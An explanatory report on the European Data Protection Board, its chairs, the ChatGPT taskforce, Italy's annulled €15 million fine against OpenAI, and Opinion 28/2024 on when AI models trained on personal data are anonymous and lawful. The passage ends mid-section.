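# The European Data Protection Board, its chairs and its position on AI models

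## What the Board is, and who has led it since 2018

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the European Union body in which national privacy regulators agree on how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data. It replaced an older group of regulators, the Article 29 Working Party, on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR started to apply. Andrea Jelinek of Austria chaired it from then until May 2023, and Anu Talus of Finland has chaired it since. Artificial intelligence has become a large part of its work because developers train AI models on text and images that contain a lot of information about people, most of whom have never dealt with the developer.

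### The main terms of the GDPR

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name qualifies, and so does a forum post that someone could trace to its writer. The data subject is the person the data relate to. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for that processing. Processing covers nearly anything done with data, from collection to deletion.

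Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR. The most familiar is consent. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest matters most for AI training, because a developer that gathers data about millions of strangers has no practical way to ask each of them for consent. A controller that relies on it does not need consent, but must weigh its own interest against the rights of the people concerned.

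Special categories are sensitive data, such as data about a person's health, religion or political opinions. Article 9 GDPR prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, so a controller that holds such data needs an exception as well as a legal basis.

### Members, votes and the one-stop-shop

Each EU country has an independent data protection authority (legally, a "supervisory authority") that enforces the GDPR. The heads of these authorities sit on the Board with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Under Article 68 GDPR, a country with several authorities, such as Germany with its federal and state authorities, gets only one joint representative (text reproduced in VeraSafe's *Article 68 EU GDPR European Data Protection Board*).

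Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply the GDPR but are not in the EU. Their authorities sit on the Board but can neither vote nor stand for Chair, according to the EDPB's membership list, *Our members*. The European Commission attends without a vote. That leaves 28 votes on ordinary business: one for each EU country and one for the Supervisor. In binding disputes, the Supervisor can vote only on questions that also affect the EU institutions. At the December 2025 meeting, the three non-EU members stated their positions on each ballot, but these were not counted, according to the minutes (EDPB, 2026).

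National authorities handle enforcement. Under the one-stop-shop, a company established in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main establishment. For many of the largest technology companies, that country is Ireland. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission described talks with "a number of global technology companies" for which it is the lead authority.

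The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they all eventually agree, the lead authority issues the decision without a ruling from the Board. Most cases close this way. For 2025 the EDPB (2026) counted 414 new cross-border cases in its register and 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, 572 of which led to final decisions. National authorities issued €1.15 billion in fines that year. The Board has no power to investigate or fine companies.

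### Guidelines, opinions and binding decisions

What the Board can do is write, and its texts differ a good deal in legal force.

The Board's guidelines explain how it interprets parts of the GDPR. They are not legally binding, and a court may interpret the law differently. Companies follow them anyway because the authorities that agreed on them also open investigations. The Board normally publishes a draft, invites public comments and then adopts a final version, which can take a long time.

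Any authority, the Chair or the Commission may ask the Board for an opinion under Article 64(2) GDPR on a matter that is of general application or has effects in more than one country. Like guidelines, these opinions do not bind companies or courts, but they have more force. If an authority departs from one, Article 65 allows another authority concerned, or the Commission, to bring the matter back to the Board for a binding decision.

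An Article 65 decision settles a dispute between authorities, usually over a draft decision against a particular company, and the authorities must carry it out. A press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), *GDPR* (2026), summarises one such case, involving the messaging service WhatsApp. The Irish authority opened an investigation in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp told people enough about its use of their data. Two years later it sent a draft decision to its counterparts, some of which objected. The authorities could not agree, so the Irish authority referred the dispute to the Board. The Board's Binding Decision 1/2021 found infringements and required the Irish authority to change its planned measures, including the amount of the fines. The Irish authority then issued the final decision and fined WhatsApp a total of €225 million.

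In 2022 the EU's General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's direct challenge to the Board's decision, ruling that the company could challenge only the Irish decision, in a national court. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling on 10 February 2026. It held that WhatsApp could sue the Board because the Board's decision had left the Irish authority no discretion over the result. The case went back to the General Court, which must now consider whether WhatsApp broke the law. A company that loses an Article 65 dispute can therefore challenge the Board in the EU courts and the national authority in the national courts.

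### The powers of the Chair

The members elect a Chair and two Deputy Chairs from among themselves, by secret ballot and simple majority. Each serves a five-year term, which can be renewed once. The Chair keeps her national post. The law requires her to represent the Board and to see that it does its work on time.

She also directs the Secretariat, which may be her most useful source of influence. According to the Board's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action* (EDPB, 2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor employs the staff, but they work exclusively under the Chair's instructions. The Secretariat had 47 staff in 2025, including support staff, and the Board's budget was €8.8 million. The staff drafted guidelines and binding decisions, and took the lead on 21 opinions that year. Directing this work gives the Chair some influence over what the members vote on, though the report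 doesn't show how far any Chair has used it.

She has little formal control over the outcome. She has one vote, like any other member, except that Article 65 gives her the deciding vote in a binding dispute if the Board has missed its deadlines and the members then split evenly.

The Chair can extend the deadline for a Board opinion, but adopting the opinion takes a majority of the members. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board's main text on AI, includes the timetable of its own adoption. The Irish authority requested the opinion on AI models under Article 64(2) on 4 September 2024. On 13 September the Chair, Talus, and the Irish authority declared the file complete, which started an eight-week clock. Talus then decided that the matter was complex enough for an extension, which the GDPR limits to six weeks. Counted from 13 September, the original deadline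 would have fallen on 8 November and the extended one on 20 December. The Board adopted the opinion on 17 December.

### Andrea Jelinek, 2018–2023

Jelinek worked in the police and the interior ministry before moving to data protection. She has a doctorate in law, specialised in asylum and immigration, and in 2003 became the first woman in Vienna to head a police commissioner's office, according to the biography in *Andrea Jelinek*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. She later ran the city's police department for foreigners, and became head of the Austrian data protection authority on 1 January 2014.

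In February 2018, the Article 29 Working Party elected Andrea Jelinek as chair to succeed Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, the head of the French data protection authority. The Working Party had less than four months left before the Board replaced it. Jordan (2018), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe Managing Director, 9 February 2018*, expected Jelinek to become the new Board's first Chair, and its members elected her in May.

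In the first years, much of the job was explaining the law to outsiders. In October 2018 Jelinek appeared before a United States Senate committee. Her written testimony, *Consumer Data Privacy* (Jelinek, 2018), introduced the GDPR as legislation that had caused "quite a few ripples in Europe and beyond". Inside Europe, the harder problem was getting some thirty authorities with different national procedures to finish cases together. The WhatsApp decision and the Vienna Statement of 28 April 2022 both date from her term. In the Vienna Statement, the authorities committed themselves to closer cooperation on enforcement, and the EDPB (2025) later attributed significant progress to it.

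The Board also sent the Commission a wish list of procedural rules it wanted harmonised. In November 2025 the EU legislature adopted a regulation on the subject, with new steps and deadlines for cross-border cases. This procedural work may prove to be Jelinek's most lasting contribution, although the regulation will apply only from 2 April 2027, nearly four years after she left. In her last weeks in office, the Board also set up a taskforce on ChatGPT.

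### Anu Talus and the Helsinki process

Jelinek did not stand for a second term. The National Law Review's *EDPB Initiates Procedure for Electing A New Chair* (2023) lists three candidates to replace her, the heads of the Bulgarian, Finnish and Dutch authorities. Ventsislav Karadjov of Bulgaria and Aleid Wolfsen of the Netherlands were Jelinek's two deputies. On 25 May 2023 the members elected Anu Talus of Finland, with 19 of 27 votes in the second round.

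According to the EDPB's *Biography Anu Talus, Chair European Data Protection Board*, Talus spent more than ten years at the Finnish Ministry of Justice, where she represented Finland in the GDPR negotiations and then led the regulation's introduction into Finnish law. She was also seconded to the European Commission's unit for international data flows. Her doctoral thesis dealt with the conflict between data protection and public access to official documents. She has headed the Finnish data protection authority since autumn 2020.

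On the day of her election, Talus's main worry was that parts of the EU's many new digital laws overlapped with the GDPR. "Grey areas are in no one's favour", she said in the EDPB's *Anu Talus elected new Chair of the European Data Protection Board* (2023), meaning both the people whose data are at stake and the businesses that need to know the rules. She also wanted to safeguard the Board's own powers.

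In an interview for Privacy Laws & Business' *Finnish commissioner Anu Talus appointed as new Chair of EDPB*, Talus said that the Board should use every tool it has, including orders to delete data. But she called deletion one of the more severe options, said she had no preference for it, and noted that the national authority would have to check whether a company had really deleted the data. She expected more Article 65 disputes because of the number of cases rather than serious disagreement, and she wanted more resources for the Secretariat.

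Both of her present deputies took office after she did. Zdravko Vukić, director of the Croatian authority, replaced Wolfsen in June 2024. Jelena Virant Burnik, Slovenia's Information Commissioner, won the other post in December 2025. The Board usually votes unanimously, but this election was contested. Four people applied, and the members first voted 15 to 13 to keep the Spanish applicant off the ballot. Virant Burnik led the first round with 11 votes and beat Jekaterina Macuka of Latvia 17 to 10 in the second.

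Talus's term runs until May 2028. In late November 2026 she spoke as Chair to the conference of German data protection authorities, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), about what she calls the Helsinki process. The name comes from a meeting in Helsinki, her home town, on 1 and 2 July 2025, where the Board adopted *The Helsinki Statement on enhanced clarity, support and engagement* (2025). The statement responds to a common complaint that organisations, especially small ones, cannot work out what the GDPR requires of them. The Board promised shorter and more practical guidance, with ready-made templates, checklists and answers to frequent questions. It also promised to consult people earlier and report publicly on what they said, to apply the law more evenly across countries, and to work more closely with regulators in other fields.

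Much of the follow-up has concerned the Board's own procedures. In December 2025 the members adopted a quality checklist and a standard timetable for drafting guidelines, on trial for two years. They had already endorsed joint draft guidelines with the Commission on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, and had begun similar work on the AI Act. In 2026 the Board adopted a common form for reporting data breaches, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance*. The form will probably help a small firm that has had a breach more than another long set of guidelines would.

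None of this changes the GDPR or gives the Board new powers. Talus told the German authorities that guidelines must be workable for the organisations that follow them and that regulators must be able to enforce them. Enforcement depends on national authorities, which she does not command. Producing workable guidelines depends on the Secretariat, whose head, Isabelle Vereecken, said in the 2025 annual report that staffing no longer matched its real needs, though she welcomed an increase for 2026.

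## The ChatGPT taskforce and joint enforcement, from 2023

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen strangers' names and email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

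### Italy's restriction and OpenAI's changes

The leak started the case, but the Garante had wider concerns. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, set them out again. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly informed its users, or the many other people whose data it had collected, and had no legal basis for training its models on those data. Some of what ChatGPT wrote about people was wrong, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13.

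On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training that addressed non-users as well as users. It had to let people in Italy object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to choose between consent and legitimate interest. The Garante also required age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media on terms agreed with it in advance.

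OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. It had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, published a privacy policy on training, and put up forms for Europeans to object or request deletion and for users to opt out of training. New users now had to enter a date of birth, and those between 13 and 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. Correction was the least developed measure. OpenAI was still researching it and meanwhile offered an email address and the deletion form.

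OpenAI's campaign consisted of newspaper notices and an interview with its chief technology officer, and the Garante objected that OpenAI had not cleared them with it first. The Garante had also let OpenAI choose legitimate interest as its legal basis without deciding the more important question of whether legitimate interest covered the training.

### Why the Board set up a taskforce

The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. The one-stop-shop therefore did not apply, and with no lead authority, every national authority could investigate and fine OpenAI for how it handled data in that authority's country. OpenAI might have faced some thirty investigations, and the authorities might have answered the same questions differently. The German federal commissioner said that Germany could follow Italy, and on 13 April the Spanish authority announced a preliminary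 investigation, according to Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023).

The Board, still under Jelinek, met by video the same day. ChatGPT came up under "any other business", after a binding decision on Facebook's data transfers to the United States. According to the minutes, EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the Garante described what it had done and the members discussed how to keep their enforcement consistent. They decided to launch a taskforce to exchange information and cooperate on possible action against OpenAI. They also agreed to prepare a mandate for one of the Board's expert groups to work on generative AI more broadly.

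The Board specified the taskforce's mandate only on 16 January 2024, nine months after creating it. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), the authorities were to share information about their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, coordinate what they said publicly about that work, and quickly identify the issues that needed a common approach.

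A month later, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority for OpenAI's cross-border processing. OpenAI told the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that later heard its appeal, that it had set up the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, and that the recognition came on 15 February 2024. Several older investigations were still open elsewhere, according to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the law firm William Fry's summary of the taskforce's report. The report covers the period before Ireland took the lead, from November 2022 to February 2024.

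### The report of 23 May 2024

The taskforce divided ChatGPT's use of personal data into five stages: collecting training data, pre-processing them, training the model, handling users' prompts and the model's output, and training again on the prompts. A company needs a legal basis at each stage. The people affected range from users, who chose to use ChatGPT, to people who may never have heard of it but whose old blog posts ended up in the training data. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for both groups, according to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*.

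The taskforce neither accepted nor rejected OpenAI's choice of legitimate interest as the legal basis for scraping data. Legitimate interest depends on a three-step test, and the taskforce gave safeguards a "special role" in the last step, which weighs the interests involved. OpenAI could improve its position by collecting less data (for example, by leaving out public social media profiles) and by deleting or anonymising personal data before training. In a passage that DailyAI quotes, the taskforce placed on OpenAI the burden of proving that these measures worked. This is demanding, because outsiders cannot easily check what a company has filtered out of a very large dataset.

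Scraping sensitive data is harder still to justify. Article 9 GDPR has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the taskforce's view, quoted in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, is that data can be publicly accessible without the person having made them so. A company that scrapes public web pages must establish that the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data available to the general public, as the law firm Philip Lee explains. The exception would cover a politician's press release announcing her illness, but not a neighbour's post about it on a public forum.

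The taskforce conceded that nobody could examine such cases one by one in a scraped dataset, and suggested filtering instead. This is practical, but an automatic filter will miss some cases, and the taskforce did not say how many a company may miss before it breaks the law.

The taskforce was firmer about OpenAI's terms of service, which made users responsible for what they typed into ChatGPT. It assessed this under fairness, a separate GDPR principle, which bars a company from passing its own duties on to its users. If an employee pastes a colleague's medical letter into the chatbot, the employee may have broken OpenAI's terms, but OpenAI now holds the letter and remains responsible for what it does with it.

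### Accuracy and the invented birth date

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Language models fit this rule badly because they generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in their training text. A chatbot asked when a little-known person was born may give a plausible but wrong date, and the model may have no record of the real one.

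The taskforce said companies should warn users that generated text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up", as quoted in GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. A warning helps readers decide how far to trust the birth date, but it does not correct the date, so a false statement about the person stays in circulation. The taskforce thought that users would probably believe it anyway. It therefore concluded that the transparency measures were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Varley (2024), *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*.

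It is much less clear what would be sufficient. When OpenAI could not correct an answer, it suggested that people ask for erasure instead. For the person with the wrong birth date, this probably means that ChatGPT gives no date rather than the right one. The taskforce noted the practice and said OpenAI should keep improving the ways people can exercise their rights. It could hardly have been much stricter without contradicting the Garante, which had accepted deletion as a fallback in April 2023.

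### What the taskforce left open

Varley's headline goes further than the report. The taskforce's views were preliminary and did not bind any authority in its own investigation. It described them as the "common denominator" of what the authorities could agree on. It neither found that OpenAI had infringed the GDPR nor ordered a remedy. The most practical part may be the annex, a questionnaire that William Fry recommends to other developers as a checklist.

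Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about privacy and AI, thought that the taskforce had avoided the main question. In Mediumis' *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* she argues that the Board should either explain why legitimate interest works differently for companies that scrape the web to train AI, or hold them to the ordinary rules. The criticism is partly fair, because a developer could learn from the report which safeguards would help its case, but not whether any set of them would be enough. But a taskforce with investigations still running could not easily have declared OpenAI's scraping lawful or unlawful. Waiting also had a drawback, since according to GRIP several authorities were reportedly holding back their cases until the taskforce had finished.

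### Italy's fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

The Tribunale di Roma lists the breaches. OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to the Garante, had informed people poorly, had no system for checking ages, and had not run the campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023. It had also failed to prove that it had identified a legal basis before it started training. A company can fail to identify a legal basis in time even if one was available, so other developers could not have learned from the fine whether legitimate interest can support training on scraped data. The list omits accuracy, one of the Garante's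 original concerns, possibly because the Garante had sent the matters it considered still ongoing to Ireland.

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also questions the amount, which was close to the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. But it considers the findings themselves hard to contest.

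In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no longer been competent to make it.

Its reasoning relied on an opinion that the Board had adopted in 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. Under that opinion, if a company from outside Europe sets up its main or only European establishment during an investigation, the case moves to that country's authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. Ireland became lead authority for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it took its final decision.

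The Garante replied that the 2019 opinion concerned continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept only breaches that had ended before February 2024. The court rejected this distinction. The Board had written that the issue arose "mainly" with continuing breaches, which the court took to mean that it could arise with others too. The court also thought it illogical to determine the kind of breach, a question for the merits of the case, before deciding which authority was competent. Other authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

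ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) treats the annulment as a transfer of the case to Ireland, which will presumably deal with the substance. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga are much less confident. In *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), they argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it up. Ireland's competence comes from OpenAI's establishment there, which happened after the conduct at issue.

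Their objection is most convincing for the unreported leak. OpenAI had 72 hours to notify the Garante, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that this deadline passed before the Irish subsidiary existed. The gap matters less for training, because Ireland can at least examine what OpenAI has done since February 2024. A single judge issued the ruling at first instance, and an appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation was still possible in June 2026. Christakis and Monga would like the EU's Court of Justice to settle the point.

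### DeepSeek and the wider taskforce

By the time of the judgment, the taskforce had a broader job. On 30 January 2025 the Garante issued another urgent order, this time against the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, restricting their processing of Italian users' data. The Board discussed it on 11 February. According to the minutes, EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), other authorities were also looking into DeepSeek, and the privacy group noyb had filed several complaints about transfers of personal data to controllers in China. A Board spokesperson told Reuters that several authorities had already started actions and more might follow, as Brussels Signal (2025) reported.

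The members extended the taskforce's scope from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general, and decided to use it to coordinate on DeepSeek. They also decided to create a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters, and left Talus to work out a proposal with the Secretariat and another member. The team was not to limit any authority's power to act. In the public announcement, EDPB (2025), Talus said both groups would help authorities in "navigating the complexities of AI" while upholding data protection.

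Sharing information early should make it less likely that two authorities demand incompatible changes from the same company, but it doesn't solve the problem that undid the Italian fine. In June 2026, Christakis and Monga counted a dozen authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel, again without a lead authority, because the company had no establishment in the EU. They argue that if DeepSeek opened an EU establishment and obtained recognition a month before the first fine, that fine and every other pending one would be invalid under the Rome court's reasoning.

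## Opinion 28/2024: when training and using an AI model is lawful

The ChatGPT taskforce dealt with one company, but in September 2024 the Irish authority asked the Board four questions about AI models in general. The first was whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The second and third were how a developer can show that legitimate interest is a suitable legal basis for training a model, and how a company can show the same for using it afterwards. The fourth was whether anyone can lawfully go on using a model that was trained unlawfully.

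The Irish authority noted that national authorities had no harmonised position, but two had already answered the first question the same way. In October 2023 the Danish authority wrote that a model contains no personal data because it is only the result of processing such data, like a statistical report. The Hamburg authority came to a similar conclusion about language models in July 2024. The Board rejected this as a general rule. Some models trained on personal data may be anonymous and others are not, so authorities must examine each one.

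Whether a model is anonymous matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Nobody can demand to have data in an anonymous model corrected or erased, and a company needs no legal basis to store or copy the model.

### How a model can contain personal data

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. It handles text as tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token more accurately. If a dentist's name and phone number appear together on many web pages, these adjustments may make the phone number the most likely continuation of the name. Anyone who opened the model's files would find no entry for the dentist, but a user who typed in the name might get the phone number.

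The EDPB says personal data from training can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. If someone can extract that data by analysing or querying the model, the Board does not consider the model anonymous, even though the data is held in mathematical form. It also rules out anonymity for models designed to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice.

### The anonymity test

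For all other models, paragraph 43 sets a two-part test. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, so a model fails if one person's address is easy to obtain, even if nobody could recover data about anyone else.

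Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and the available technology. The Board therefore accepts different answers for public and internal models. An unknown number of people can try unknown methods on a public model. An employer can restrict an internal model to its staff, but must still consider what would happen if it leaked.

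The developer has to supply the evidence. The Board's list includes the choice of sources, the removal of personal data before training, audits, tests against known attacks, and techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the model. No single item is decisive. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried. An output filter, which blocks personal data before the user sees them, helps when someone queries the model but not when someone has the model's files. If the documentation does not convince the authority, the authority can find that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability duty, which is to be able to prove compliance.

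General-purpose chatbots will rarely pass the Board's test. Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen, points out that users can retrieve training data with a prompt as simple as "Who is …?" (Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*). *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes a way of adapting a language model to health data without memorising details that identify patients, but concludes that the adapted model still fails the test because the underlying model could reproduce other people's data from its original training.

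### The Hamburg thesis

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI), sets out the opposing view most fully. It argues that when a model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", these fragments reveal nothing about her, and that the model contains only statistical relationships between fragments, drawn from all the training text together. The EU Court of Justice had treated identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or object. Hamburg argued that tokens and weights do not, so it does not matter what means of identification anyone has.

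In response to research that had extracted training data from models, Hamburg argued that a model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence. It said real extraction usually takes a targeted attack, which requires expertise and access to the training data for comparison, and may be illegal in Germany. On this view, people have rights over what they type into a chatbot and what it generates, but not over the model.

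The German federal authority took the other side, opening a consultation with the statement that models can reproduce personal information from their training data (BfDI, 2025). Hamburg itself may have given up the thesis. According to Pesch, two independent sources reported that it did so expressly at a court hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) suggested a position in between, in which the prompt is the means of identification and the answer depends on how likely anyone is to use that prompt in a given application.

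### What the memorisation research supports

Researchers say a model has memorised a text if training has encoded it in the weights. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested an open family of models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data. Given the text that came before each item, the largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses far more often than phone numbers.

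These figures are hard to reconcile with Hamburg's claim that a model stores no personal data, but some of the matches may be correct guesses. If a prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model can often infer the email address even if it wasn't in the training data. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled for such hints in 32 languages, and recall fell to nearly zero. Many of the phone numbers the models got right followed a prompt that already contained most of the digits, such as a fax number from the same office.

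Two other papers call for similar caution. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing a training text proves nothing until researchers have compared it with similar text the model never saw. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a model produced hundreds of strings that looked like phone numbers, but only about 15 matched real ones in the training data.

Hamburg was therefore right that plausible output is weak evidence of storage, but wrong to conclude that nothing is stored. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered passages of books from commercial models, and the passages were far too long to be coincidence. They also mention a German copyright ruling, then under appeal, that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. A famous novel appears online many more times than most people's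 addresses do, so the result is little evidence of how often a model holds private details. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models have more trouble reconstructing details about people who rarely appear in the data.

The research as a whole supports the Board's case-by-case approach. It also suggests that requiring the test to hold for every person is very strict, since the result for a large model may depend on the best-known people in its training data.

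### EDPS v SRB

On 4 September 2025, in a case unrelated to AI, the Court of Justice ruled on what counts as personal data. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to identify the writers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about this.

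According to the CJEU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. They may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people concerned. A case note, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, calls this the "relative" approach. The ruling concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data identically.

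The Court's approach suggests that the same AI model could be personal data for its developer, which can compare the output with the training set, but not for a hospital that runs it under tight restrictions. The Board already moves toward this view by distinguishing between public and internal models. Developers gain less from the ruling because the Court assessed the duty to inform people from the collector's point of view at the time of collection. A developer therefore could not avoid that duty by arguing that its customers cannot identify anyone.

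The judgment gives less support to Hamburg's position. The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, so there is no need to examine its content, purpose or effect. Hamburg interpreted "relating to" a person more narrowly, requiring a targeted link. But Deloitte received readable comments, and the Court did not have to decide whether a model's weights relate to anybody.

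### Why there is no threshold

The Opinion gives no figure for how small a likelihood counts as "insignificant". Because authorities assess anonymity case by case, a developer may learn whether its model is anonymous only when an authority investigates. The underlying difficulty, as Pesch describes it, is that the law treats a model as either anonymous or not, while in practice the effort needed to identify someone varies.

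Respondents to the federal authority's consultation agreed on little. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. A sixth of the submissions said language models are never anonymous, a sixth said they always are, and the rest favoured an assessment based on risk. The risk of extraction was real or high according to 37% of answers and low according to 27%. Respondents named several ways of measuring this risk, but 28% of answers said such tests reveal little about anonymity.

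The Board explains in paragraphs 14 to 16 why it left the matter open. National authorities are responsible for investigating particular models, the questions cover too many kinds of model for one text to address every situation, and the technology changes quickly. At least one industry group, the German digital association Bitkom (2025), was content with this and expressly supported a test based on likelihood, since it does not require developers to remove every trace of personal data.

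The Board was probably right not to set a numerical limit. The memorisation studies produced very different rates depending on how much help the prompt gave, so a limit would mean little without an agreed test. But the Opinion gives examples only of models that fail, and the Board could have described one that passes as well.

### Legitimate interest in three steps

Training on personal data needs a legal basis even if the finished model is anonymous. The Board points out that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases, so a developer may choose legitimate interest without first ruling out consent. The developer must then pass a three-step test and document its reasoning.

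First, the interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraud can both qualify. Most commercial developers should meet these requirements, though an interest stated as "future AI products" would probably be too vague.

The second step is to check that the processing is necessary, which means that it serves the purpose and that no less intrusive method would achieve it just as effectively. If a model that involves no personal data would achieve the purpose, using personal data is unnecessary. Authorities should pay particular attention to the amount of data. For example, a developer that wants to use forum posts to teach a model conversational English may have to explain why it kept the real names, since the Board suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones where the details don't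 matter.

Third, the company weighs its interest against those of the people affected. The risks the Board mentions include identity theft, damage to reputation and self-censorship by people who feel watched. Financial and location data count as especially intrusive. The company also considers benefits, such as better access to healthcare. People in the training data and people who use the finished product face different risks, so the company must consider each group separately.

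Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. It matters whether the data were public, what privacy settings the website offered, whether the person had any relationship with the developer, and whether they knew that the data were online. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people could reasonably expect it. The Board cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh the interests of users who did not expect such extensive processing, particularly children.

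If the balance goes against the company, it can add safeguards, but measures that the law already requires do not count. For example, deleting phone numbers does not count if the developer must do so to comply with data minimisation, the rule against using more data than necessary. Letting people opt out without giving a reason could count, because the ordinary right to object depends on the person's particular situation. The company can also erase data on request where the law would not require it, block personal data in the output once the model is in use, or leave time between collection and training for people to object. The Board lists separate safeguards for web scraping.

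The principle is sensible but awkward to apply because, as the Board acknowledges, the same measure may be compulsory in one case and voluntary in another. A developer therefore can't always tell in advance which safeguards will improve its position.

### A chatbot trained unlawfully on forum posts

If a company copies millions of posts from a motoring forum and trains a chatbot on them, and an authority later finds that it had no legal basis, the authority can fine the company or temporarily restrict the processing. It can also order the company to erase the posts it used unlawfully. If that is impossible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any order must be proportionate, so the authority considers the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

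Erasing one person's data from a model is harder than deleting a row from a database because, as *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes, there may be no separate record to delete. Pesch considers removal possible but laborious, and warns that it can make the remaining data easier to extract. In the German consultation, 76% of answers on people's rights favoured measures outside the model, such as filters. A filter may be enough for one forum user, although the data stays in the model.

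What happens to the chatbot afterwards depends on who runs it and whether it still contains personal data. The Board describes three scenarios.

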